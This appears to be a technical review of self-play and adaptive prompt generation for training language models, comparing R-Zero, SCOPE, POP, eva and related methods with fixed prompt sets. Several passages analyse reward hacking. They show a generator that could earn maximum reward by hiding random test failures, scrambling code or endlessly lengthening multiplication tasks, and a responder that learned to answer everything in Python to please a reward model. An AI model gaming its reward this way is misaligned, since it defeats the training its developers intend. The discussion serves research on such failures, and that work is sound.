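If the responder passes a pass/fail task with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which Rutherford and colleagues call learnability. Learnability is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.09 when *p* is 0.9, and zero when the responder always passes or always fails and so has nothing to learn from.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower bound on the responder's expected improvement from training on it. The paper concludes that high-variance tasks have the most room for learning. That goes further than the proof, since a lower bound doesn't rule out large improvements from low-variance tasks.

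The generator's reward is usually a simpler formula with the same peak. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

$$r_{\text{generator}} = 1 - 2\,\big|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|$$

| Success rate | Variance | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |

Both columns rank tasks the same way, but the reward falls faster than the variance. At a success rate of 90%, the variance is still 36% of its maximum, while the reward is only 20%.

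The next table applies the three rules to the four prompts from the worked example for eva, with the same invented rewards. The regret column is eva's estimate, the best reward minus the worst. The failure column is 1 minus the average reward.

| Prompt | Average reward | Regret (estimated) | Failure | Middling difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
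| Explain leap years to a child | 0.55 | **0.40** | 0.45 | **0.90** |
| Report the contents of an unopened letter | 0.10 | 0.04 | **0.90** | 0.20 |
| Suggest a name for a cat | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A search for failures picks the prompt about the letter, which nobody can report on. Estimated regret and the middling rule both pick the leap-year prompt. Estimated regret scores the cat prompt half as high as the leap-year prompt, while the middling rule scores the two almost equally.

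The middling rule uses only the average. When every answer either passes or fails, an average of 0.5 means half the answers passed, so the variance must be high. With graded scores, the same average can come from a mix of good and bad answers or from several equally mediocre ones, so the rule suits maths better than essays.

Success rates can also be misleading on pass/fail tasks. If a prompt asks the responder to guess a coin toss, the success rate stays at 50% forever and the responder learns nothing. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that using success rates to find tasks near the responder's ability takes little compute, but doesn't establish how much training on those tasks would help. Its own method rewards the generator when training on a task would change the responder's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. For coding, the reference set is a fixed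 collection of outside problems with correct solutions, so this more direct measure relies on the kind of data that the fourth view tries to avoid.

### R-Zero, the maths loop that others build on

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. One copy becomes the generator and the other the responder. Huang, Yu and colleagues chose maths because a program can easily check whether two answers are the same.

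The loop has no answer key. The responder answers each question ten times, the most common answer counts as correct, and *p* is the share of answers that match it. If six of the ten answers are "12", then 12 counts as correct, *p* is 0.6, and the generator's reward is 0.8. Repetition reduces this reward. A program groups similar questions, and each question's penalty is its group's share of the batch. If this question's group makes up a quarter of the batch, the reward falls to 0.55.

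After this stage, the generator pauses its training and writes 8,000 questions. The responder trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. The upper limit removes easy questions, and the lower limit removes questions on which the answers vary widely, often because the question is ambiguous or has no proper answer. The responder earns a reward for matching the majority answer. Then the loop starts again.

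But answers can agree and still be wrong. If six of ten contain the same mistake, the question passes the filter and the responder learns the mistake.

In the paper's results tables, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6% to 49.9% on maths and from 26.3% to 31.2% on general reasoning. The abstract gives different gains, 6.5 and 7.5 points. The three other models gained between 2.1 and 5.1 points on maths.

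Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended requests, because two good essays are never identical. How maths training in this style affects a model's conversation is less clear. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-8B-Base, and the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 8.9% to 8.0%. Its IFEval score fell by more. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero on the same model, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 12.9% to 18.4%, and its IFEval score also rose. They took the best checkpoint before scores began to drop, which may explain part of the difference.

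### Language Self-Play: one model, both roles

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to open-ended requests by using a reward model as the judge. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both roles. It is given an instruction to write a task, then answers the task as it would answer a user.

Its generator earns the negative of the responder's average reward, so it searches for failures rather than prompts of middling difficulty. The attacker and defender games also search for failures, but here the search covers requests of every kind. If three prompts bring the responder average rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the generator's advantages are −0.3, −0.1 and +0.4, and training makes prompts like the third more likely. A KL penalty discourages the generator from earning reward with meaningless strings.

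The sample prompts get harder during training and eventually become too hard. After 500 iterations, the sample prompt is a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ. After 1,000, it is a request for a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it is a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The responder's answers to the last two include an acknowledgement that the task may be impossible, followed by a design.

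In some runs the play broke down altogether. With one reward model, the responder learned to answer most requests in Python code, whatever the request, because that earned a high reward. Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model gives each exchange up to seven points, two of them for the prompt alone: whether the task is identifiable, and whether the instruction is clear and specific. If *V* is the reward model's average score for the answers to a prompt and $V_Q$ is their average quality score, the two players' average rewards on that prompt become

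$$\text{responder: } V + V_Q \qquad\qquad \text{generator: } V_Q - V$$

The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players are rewarded for quality. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the generator's reward is now highest where the original model rates an exchange well and the reward model rates it badly. Such a prompt might be clear and difficult, or the two models might just score the exchange differently.

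The main test was the win rate against the original model on AlpacaEval. The original model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself, so the starting point is 33%. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without it. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so this half-point difference is well within sampling error. Kuba and colleagues also applied self-play to a model that had already trained on a prompt collection. The quality score seemed to matter more there, as the win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with it and fell to 40.0% without it. Most of the visible improvement was on a small group of conversational prompts, and the model got worse on another group that resembles ordinary chatbot requests.

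J-Zero also rewards its generator for low average scores, but it filters the tasks before training the responder. The generator writes a large pool of tasks, the responder answers each several times, and training uses only the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. The unopened letter would earn the generator a high reward but then be filtered out. Chu and colleagues describe this as a version of R-Zero's filter for continuous scores. This filtering avoids the problem with equally mediocre answers, but it can still select prompts whose scores vary only because the judge is noisy.

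With this method and a judge that learns alongside the two players, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 9.6 to 20.8 on the average of three open-ended tests, and from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers. The largest change was on AlpacaEval, from 6.2% to 28.6%. Some of that increase may come from learning to reply in the way a chat test expects, since training started from a base model.

### POP: tasks and rubrics from ordinary text

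A model that invents tasks without any source text can draw only on what it has already learned. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the model text to base its tasks on. Its method, POP, uses the kind of text used in pretraining: medical articles for health questions, book descriptions for creative writing, and web pages for general requests.

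One model does every job. It reads a passage of up to 1,024 words, then writes a request and a reference answer based on it. Next, it writes 32 answers to the request without the passage. It then rereads the passage and writes a rubric of up to five criteria that should separate the good answers from the bad ones. A criterion for a health question might include the correct dose, copied from the passage. Finally, the model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on every criterion and takes a weighted average.

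The best and worst answers form a preference pair for DPO. POP drops the pair if the scores are tied or the lengths differ by more than 100 words. It also drops malformed output, which is common with a weak model. For health questions, the base model's 4,096 requests produced only 1,381 usable pairs.

POP has no difficulty reward, and its generator doesn't learn to write better prompts. It selects for difficulty only by removing tasks where every answer scores the same. POP therefore tests whether a model can supply its own prompts and grades, but not whether the prompts need to adapt.

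The results are for Qwen2.5-7B after one round of training. The first two rows are rubric scores, the third is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction, and the last is a win rate against GPT-4.

| Test | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 questions) | 26.7 → 29.6 | 40.4 → 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
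| IFEval | 31.8 → 36.7 | 70.3 → 72.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.3 → 16.2 | 50.1 → 53.8 |

The gains are modest but appear in every row. To check whether the model had only learned from the extra text, Huang, Chou and colleagues trained one model to continue the same documents and another to imitate the reference answers. POP did better than both in seven of the eight comparisons, so most of its benefit seems to come from comparing good answers with bad ones.

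### SCOPE step by step

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) combines documents and rubrics with a generator that learns. It starts with three copies of one instruction-tuned model. The generator and responder learn, while the judge stays frozen. The documents come from Wikipedia, which the responder can search.

Each round first trains the generator:

1. The generator receives a document and a type of task: a question that needs a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing. It searches for related passages and writes a task.
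2. The judge applies two quality gates. The task must name things clearly enough for a search to find them, and it must draw on the document. Without the gates, the generator drifted toward generic tasks.
3. If the task passes, the judge uses the source material to write a rubric of at least three yes-or-no criteria.
4. The responder sees only the task. It searches Wikipedia and writes eight answers.
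5. The judge grades every answer, and the average share of criteria met, $\bar g$, determines the generator's reward.

The generator's reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{format}} \;+\; \text{gate} \times \Big(1 - 2\,\big|\,\bar g - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\Big)$$

where the gate is 1 if the task passes and 0 if it fails. The difficulty term is R-Zero's formula with the rubric score in place of the agreement rate.

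The responder trains next. The updated generator writes new tasks, and steps 2 to 5 repeat to score them. SCOPE keeps the tasks that pass the gates and have an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. The responder's reward is its rubric score, reduced for very long answers, plus smaller rewards for correct format and for searching. Both players train with GRPO for 20 steps each per round.

Suppose a rubric has four criteria, and the eight answers meet 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 of them. The average score is 18/32, or 0.56, and the difficulty reward is 0.88. Now suppose all eight answers meet the same two criteria and miss the other two. The average is exactly 0.5, so the generator gets the full reward of 1 and the task passes the filter. But the rubric scores are all equal, so the responder can learn only from differences in format, searching and length.

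Kwan and colleagues justify the reward with an inequality that holds for any score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{variance} \;\le\; \bar g\,(1 - \bar g)$$

The right-hand side is largest at one half. With pass/fail rewards the two sides are equal, but with rubric scores the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the variance. The filter from 0.2 to 0.8 keeps this bound at 0.16 or above, but the variance itself can still be zero. How often this happens depends on how varied the responder's answers are. Choosing tasks by their measured spread, as J-Zero does, would exclude these cases.

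Three rounds of SCOPE improved all three models. The scores are averages over eight open-ended tests, from research reports to creative writing:

| Model | Start | After round 1 | After round 3 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 34.8 | 10.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 43.1 | 5.4 |

These gains are about as large as those from training on roughly 9,000 collected prompts. The models also improved by 7.8 to 13.8 points on short factual questions, although SCOPE did not train them on any.

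Part of the improvement comes from practice with the search tool. Kwan and colleagues note that the model learns the format for searching over several turns in the first round, so they use the model after round 1 as the baseline when they study what it learned. From round 1 to round 3, it gains between 2.7 and 3.9 points.

SCOPE's improvement in creative writing depended on writing tasks, one of its four task types. Training on all four types raised Qwen3-8B's creative writing score from 24.9 to 28.4, while training without the writing tasks lowered it to 20.3. This weakens the paper's suggestion that the improvement shows skills transferring from tasks based on documents.

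### The information gap

POP and SCOPE both give the judge text that the responder isn't given. Without it, the judge would have no information that the responder lacks. If neither had learned when a bridge opened, the judge couldn't tell a correct date from an invented one, but even a weak judge can check the date against an article that states it. The text makes checking an answer easier than writing one, and it adds facts to training that the model may not have learned before.

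Kwan and colleagues describe this gap with two conditions from information theory. The first is that the task must depend on the document. The second concerns the rubric *R*, given the task *q* and the document *d*:

$$H(R \mid q) \;>\; H(R \mid q, d)$$

*H* is entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the rubric. The gap is how much reading the document reduces that uncertainty for someone who has already seen the task. Suppose the task asks who paid for the bridge, and the rubric requires the answer given in the document. If there are eight equally likely answers, reading the document removes three bits of uncertainty. If the task is to write a poem about autumn and the rubric would be the same whatever the document said, reading it removes none.

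A large gap alone doesn't make a task useful, since a rubric that demanded the seventh word of the article would also produce one. The responder needs a reasonable way to find the missing information. In SCOPE, it can search the collection the article came from, so it can learn to close the gap. In POP, it answers from memory, so the text mainly helps the judge rank the answers, and a lucky guess may win.

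An experiment with Qwen3-8B shows that SCOPE's responder learned both to look for missing facts and to write them up. Kwan and colleagues had the model after one round of training do the searches and the model after three rounds write the answers, then swapped the roles. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, the later model's searches added 3.6 points and its answer-writing added 0.9. On Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, its searches added 0.6 points and its answer-writing added 2.7.

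The evidence from POP is weaker. Huang, Chou and colleagues had the model write rubrics with and without the passage, and used a stronger model to check the resulting pairs. The better answer was marked as better in 85% of pairs with the passage and 82% without it. After training, the HealthBench score was 29.6 with the passage and about 29 without it, a difference smaller than the standard error. Removing the passage from the request-writing step as well lowered the score further, which suggests that the passage also helps by supplying better and more varied topics.

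G-Zero creates a gap without any documents. Its generator writes a question and a hint. The responder answers the question without the hint, and the generator's main reward is the amount by which the hint makes that answer less likely:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

Here *q* is the question, *h* is the hint and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the tokens of the unaided answer. A δ of 0.05, which is typical of the pairs used for training, means the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. The responder then answers again with the hint, and DPO treats the new answer as the better one without a judge comparing the two.

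The weakness is that a hint can change an answer without improving it. For example, "Reply in French" would make an English answer very unlikely and so get a high δ. Huang, Liu and colleagues penalize long hints and train the responder only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because they suspect that high-δ hints often give the solution away. The responder therefore never trains on the hints that earn the generator the most reward.

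The hint also comes from a model with the same starting knowledge as the responder, so it can remind the responder of something but can't supply a new fact. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose only slightly, from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### How "data-free" are these methods?

Most of these papers call their method "data-free" or say that it starts from "zero data". They mean that nobody supplies training prompts or model answers. Other human material remains:

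| Method | Starting models | Outside material in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Mostly base models | None, but only maths questions |
| Language Self-Play | Instruction-tuned | A reward model trained on preference data |
| J-Zero | Mostly base models | A reward model trained on preference data |
| G-Zero | One base, one instruction-tuned | A written list of task types |
| POP | One base, one instruction-tuned | Medical articles, book descriptions or web pages |
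| SCOPE | Instruction-tuned | English Wikipedia from 2018 and a search tool |

An instruction-tuned model has already learned from many human prompts and judgements, and it uses that knowledge when it writes tasks and grades answers. Kwan and colleagues chose such models deliberately. They argue that self-play is most relevant once a model has absorbed the available human data and needs another source of improvement, which would make self-play an extension of human data rather than a replacement for it.

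People also still decide what the prompts are about. G-Zero's instruction lists writing, advice, coding and other kinds of request, and limits maths and logic to about one in six. POP uses medical articles when the test is about health and book descriptions when it is about fiction. Choosing a corpus takes far less work than writing thousands of prompts, but it gives the generator information about how people will use the model, much as a prompt collection does.

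*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds some human data to R-Zero's loop. Its method, R-Few, shows the generator a few human examples and trains the responder on both human and generated tasks of medium difficulty.

POP's results give a rough idea of how much the earlier human data matters, because the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B differ mainly in their instruction tuning. POP raised the base version's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.3% to 16.2%, while the instruction-tuned version scored 50.1% before POP. This was only one round of training on fewer than 2,000 pairs, so more self-play could improve a base model further. But J-Zero trained for much longer and raised Qwen3-4B-Base from only 2.5% to 4.8% on the main prompts of Arena-Hard's harder second version.

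## The case for fixed prompts and against long self-play

Sceptics doubt that training the prompt generator is worthwhile. Fixed prompts have practical advantages, and choosing well among them may bring much of the benefit of adapting prompts to the responder. A generator trained for long enough may also learn to keep earning reward while the responder learns nothing useful.

### What a fixed set offers

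Prompts collected from users show what people ask for, whereas a generator's prompts only have to earn reward. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds a requirement to a prompt when the responder's answers to it look equally good. One prompt was for a friendly email telling an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note. Every answer got full marks, so the tutor model added a requirement to name the specific policy. The scores then varied, which restored the training signal, but the prompt didn't give the policy's name, so the responder couldn't know it. An answer containing the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" kept full marks, while one that told the employee to ask a supervisor got 60 out of 100.

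A developer can read a fixed set of prompts before training and remove private data, duplicates and copies of test questions. An online generator writes its prompts during the run, when only automatic checks are fast enough to screen them. Fixed prompts also make experiments easier to interpret, because if two runs use the same prompts, any difference in results comes from the training method or from chance.

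If the prompt set is fixed, difficulty measurements made for one model can be partly reused for another. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ranked the 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty for two models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.68, and more than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both models.

### Choosing prompts within the set

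Xiao and colleagues measured difficulty by having a model answer each prompt ten times and averaging the rewards. They checked a sample against GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and over 85% of those prompts fell in the same difficulty quartile under both measures. They then trained with DPO on only the easiest 30% of prompts.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, instead chose prompts on which the reward model clearly separates the answers. Their score averages over all pairs of sampled answers:

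$$\text{PVar}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

PVar is 0 when all rewards are equal and approaches 0.25 when every pair has a clear winner. One extreme answer can dominate eva's best-minus-worst gap, but not PVar. For example, rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a wider gap than rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, but a lower PVar (0.10 compared with 0.20). In all six comparisons that Guo and colleagues ran, choosing training prompts by PVar gave a win rate one or two points higher than choosing them by the gap.

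They also prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its PVar, so prompts with a PVar near zero can hardly change the model. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, it doesn't show that high-PVar prompts produce large or beneficial changes.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length:

| Model and prompts | Chosen subset | Chosen | Random, same size | Full set |
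|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, UltraFeedback | easiest 30% | 38.9% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | easiest 30% | 31.4% | 27.9% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | top half by PVar | 31.2% | 31.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | top half by PVar | 36.2% | 34.9% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | top half by PVar | 36.2% | 33.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback with its original labels | top 10% by PVar | 34.3% | – | 32.5% |

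So a well-chosen part of a fixed set can beat the whole. Some of these gains are probably overstated. Xiao and colleagues chose 30% after trying other shares on AlpacaEval 2 itself, although the Tulu model's Arena-Hard score also rose, from 38.8% to 40.1%. The last row has no random 10% for comparison, so the full set may have done worse only because the model trained on it for longer.

It is also unclear which prompts to choose. On Mistral, choosing easy prompts helped much more than choosing by PVar, although both papers used the same prompts and reward model. Difficulty mattered less for a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 34.3% after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% after training on the same number of easier ones. For weaker models, Xiao's results are evidence against a generator that looks for prompts with low average rewards, as Language Self-Play's does.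 They are also evidence against a simple curriculum, since training from easy to hard did no better than training in random order.

The best evidence that selection should continue during training comes from maths. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) sorts a fixed pool of prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model gets right. For each bin, the method estimates how much the rewards currently vary and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To fill each place in a batch, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate and takes a prompt from the bin with the highest draw. The estimates for unused bins become more uncertain, so the method eventually tries those bins again.

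With uniform sampling, training raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 37.5% to at best 41.6%. Choosing prompts adaptively raised it to 42.9%, a gain about a third larger. Choosing them once before training gave half to two thirds of that extra improvement. Neither method added new prompts. But selection can't make a prompt useful if the model never solves it, and for about half of the prompts in the pool, the untrained model got all eight answers right or all eight wrong.

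Even selection may not be worth the extra time. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method for online DPO that picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then picks the pairs of answers to label. It had no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. One likely reason is that the method selects before the judge has scored anything. For example, a model's answers to a request for a cat's name are very uncertain, but they may all be equally good. The method did prevent some training failures in Gemma 2B. Oh and colleagues tested only this method, on models of up to seven billion parameters.

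A developer can also keep the prompts and adapt the grading. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared several methods on three tests of instruction-following:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and fixed rubrics | 50.5 |
| Harder rewrites that ignore the responder's progress | 50.2 |
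| Fixed prompts, rubrics aimed at the responder's current weaknesses | 51.0 |
| eva, adapted to use rubrics | 51.0 |
| Requirements added when answers look equally good | 52.0 |

Adapting the rubrics worked as well as eva's rewriting of the prompts. Kim and colleagues still conclude that prompts must change eventually, because no rubric can separate answers of the same quality. Their tutor judged 8% of the prompts too easy for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 41% too easy for one with four billion, so a fixed set may become too easy sooner for a stronger model.

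### How a generator can win without teaching

The theoretical case against long self-play comes from researchers who use it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. The responder tries each bug eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the generator earns

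$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and −1 for an invalid bug. The best bug is hard but not impossible. With only eight attempts, a very hard bug often looks impossible, so the generator's expected reward peaks when each attempt has about a 26% chance of success. Wei and colleagues put the figure at around 20%.

The generator could reach this target without setting a useful task. If it were free to change the tests that decide whether a repair works, it could write one that passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give consistent results wouldn't prevent this, because a test could compute its "random" result from the text of the repaired code. In Wei and colleagues' system, the deciding tests come from the original software, but the generator could still hide a random failure in the code and scramble the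 rest so that nobody could find it. In each case the generator earns its maximum reward and the responder has no way to improve.

Wei and colleagues describe a second strategy, the "tunnel-vision" challenger, that needs much less freedom. The generator picks one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as long multiplication, and makes the numbers longer as the responder improves. It can also chain several moderately hard tasks together and require success on all of them.

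### Ever longer multiplication

A calculation shows which generator rewards allow this strategy. Suppose that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² small steps, the responder gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The responder's success rate is then $0.99^{n^2}$.

| Digits in each number | Success rate | Zero-sum reward | Middling-difficulty reward | Estimated regret (best − average of eight) |
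|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 78% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 53% | 0.47 | **0.95** | 0.47 |
| 12 | 24% | 0.76 | 0.47 | **0.65** |
| 20 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.01% | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the zero-sum reward, the generator scores highest by using numbers so long that all eight of the responder's answers are wrong. The responder therefore learns nothing from the start. True regret has the same weakness because it equals the failure rate when every task has a correct answer.

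The other two rewards favour lengths at which some answers succeed, so the responder learns at first. If its error rate per step falls to 0.1%, the generator moves from 8 digits to 26 under the middling rule, or from 12 to 37 under estimated regret, and earns about as much as before. If the error rate then stops falling, the generator still has no incentive to change the subject. The answers still differ, so training keeps updating the model, but the updates no longer improve it. The argument therefore holds against both rewards, although the responder has become good at multiplication by then.

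It applies especially directly to eva's online formula. For pass/fail tasks, Wei's reward for a valid bug is 1.8 times eva's best-minus-average score, minus 0.8, so the same tasks maximize both.

A reward based on regret would avoid this problem if it compared the responder with the best version of itself that training could produce. If that version made errors in 0.1% of steps, the reward would fall to zero for tasks of every length once the responder reached the same error rate, and the generator would have to find another subject. But nobody knows in advance how good that version would be. The regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues describe arises because ordinary regret counts failures that the learner can't avoid. Koyluoglu mentions an older alternative, which rewards tasks on which the success rate is changing. That reward would also disappear when learning stopped, although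 detecting a change takes repeated measurements.

In preference training, the generator can also adjust difficulty by changing the number of requirements in a prompt. If a responder meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them in a three-requirement prompt 51% of the time. Once it meets each one 90% of the time, its success rate on a six-requirement prompt is 53%. As the responder improves, the generator could keep adding requirements to the same kind of request indefinitely.

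### Does training find the winning strategy?

A generator won't necessarily learn a winning strategy just because one exists. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The model scored higher throughout than one trained on human-written problem descriptions.

But those runs lasted only 150 training steps, and removing the success rate from the generator's reward made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy number gives the generator too little information about what makes a bug suitable. If so, the generator had barely begun to optimize difficulty, and the good results don't show what would happen if it did so well.

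Wei and colleagues propose a "shallower" challenger. It should base its tasks on large and varied real data, such as code repositories or documents, and stay close to the strategy in its written instructions. It may learn to produce valid tasks and roughly judge their difficulty, but training should stop before the challenger adopts the tunnel-vision strategy. They don't say how to detect that point.

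eva's frozen rewriter is an extreme case of a shallow challenger, since it can't learn any strategy. Its choice of seeds could still narrow over time. The remedy also gives up part of the original promise of self-play. In Go, more play against a strong opponent helps because the rules define what winning means. Here, a generator that plays its own game perfectly is the problem.

### Language without people

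Wei and colleagues also argue that long self-play is a poor way to improve how a model communicates with people. Two players that only need to understand each other can develop a more efficient private language. Small artificial agents have done so in communication games, and closed teams of engineers do something similar when they fill their documents with acronyms outsiders don't understand.

A strategy learned without human players can also fail when people are involved. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

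These are analogies, and the paper doesn't measure any loss of natural language. After training on tasks specified by tests, its model even got better at repairing problems described in ordinary English. In preference training, a KL penalty and a reward model trained on human choices help keep the responder's writing normal, but they don't always work. The responder in Language Self-Play, for example, began answering ordinary requests in Python. The generator may have even less protection, because its reward often depends on the answers rather than on whether a person would write the prompt. Wei and colleagues recommend continued training on current human language for any system meant to improve communication.

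### The learnable-information condition

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation of why self-play loops stall. They argue that improvement lasts only if each round's data contain more structure that the model can learn, which harder tasks and higher rewards don't guarantee.

To define learnable structure, they look for the shortest complete description of the data *X*:

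$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\Big] \Big\}$$

Here |*P*| is the number of bits needed to describe a predictive model *P*, and the second term is the number of bits needed to describe the data using *P*. The search covers only models within a given limit on size and computation. The length of the best model, $|P^\star|$, called epiplexity, measures learnable structure. The remaining information looks random to a learner with those limits. One sentence repeated a thousand times has little structure or randomness, while a list of coin tosses has a lot of randomness but almost no structure. Longer multiplication problems are harder, but most of them repeat a rule the responder has already seen.

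From this, Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that the generator and judge must improve along with the responder, that the responder's size or computing budget must grow, and that the system must seek new information from outside.

The paper's mathematics supports much less than its title claims. One inequality, taken from earlier work, shows that when a function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, a limited learner is less certain predicting the input from the output than the output from the input. A generator can therefore set a task that is harder to solve than to create, even without outside data. But if reversing the function is infeasible, the responder can't learn to do it, so the task is useless for training. Liu, Qi and colleagues accept that the gap helps only when the responder can learn something from it. A second inequality shows that a larger budget never makes the shortest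 description longer. Neither inequality proves that self-play must stop without rising epiplexity, or that the three demands would keep it going.

Liu, Qi and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for nine rounds on self-made coding tasks. The responder's rewards rose overall while epiplexity fluctuated. For tasks that ask for a program matching given inputs and outputs, epiplexity rose from 77,000 bits to 459,000 in one round, then fell back to 77,000 two rounds later. They interpret this as unstable learning. But the measurements cluster around two values for each task type, which may mean that the estimation procedure switched between two stopping points. The published results also lack test accuracy for the same rounds, so they can't show whether epiplexity predicts real improvement.

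Liu, Qi and colleagues caution that few researchers have tested the measure and that learnable structure need not be useful. An invented language with elaborate grammar, for example, would have plenty of learnable structure. Their condition does not favour fixed prompts either. They argue that a fixed collection of outside material also runs out, because the system keeps training on the same content.

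## Do prompts that adapt beat fixed prompt sets?

A run with adaptive prompts usually differs from a run with fixed prompts in several ways at once. The responder gets prompts it hasn't seen before, the system picks them with the responder's weaknesses in mind, and the generator may be learning too. A claim that adaptive prompts win can therefore be an answer to any of four questions:

- **New data.** Do additional prompts help, wherever they come from?
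- **Selection.** Does it help to choose prompts by the responder's current scores?
- **Learning.** Must the generator keep learning, or will a frozen one do?
- **Human prompts.** Does the result beat the same number of new prompts written by people?

Some of the most striking self-play results can't be used to answer any of these questions, because the experiments had no fixed-prompt run. For example, Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero keeps improving for at least ten rounds while R-Zero and G-Zero get worse after two, but all three methods write their own prompts. The useful comparisons come from eva, Self-RedTeam and SCOPE.

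### eva's gain, one step at a time

Ye and colleagues first trained Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, which raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%. They then ran several versions of a second training round on this model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Second round of training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 55.0% | 8.66 |
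| Old prompts chosen by reward gap, no rewriting | 55.3% | 54.2% | 8.69 |
| Rewrites of seeds chosen uniformly | 57.5% | 53.4% | 8.71 |
| Rewrites of seeds chosen by reward gap (eva) | 60.1% | 55.4% | 8.90 |
| New human prompts | 59.8% | 55.7% | 8.64 |

On Arena-Hard, a round of training on rewrites of uniformly chosen seed prompts adds 5.9 points. When prompts are selected by reward gap, rewriting them adds 4.8 points. Selecting by reward gap adds 3.7 points without rewriting and 2.6 with it. So most of eva's gain comes from new prompts, and less from adapting them to the responder.

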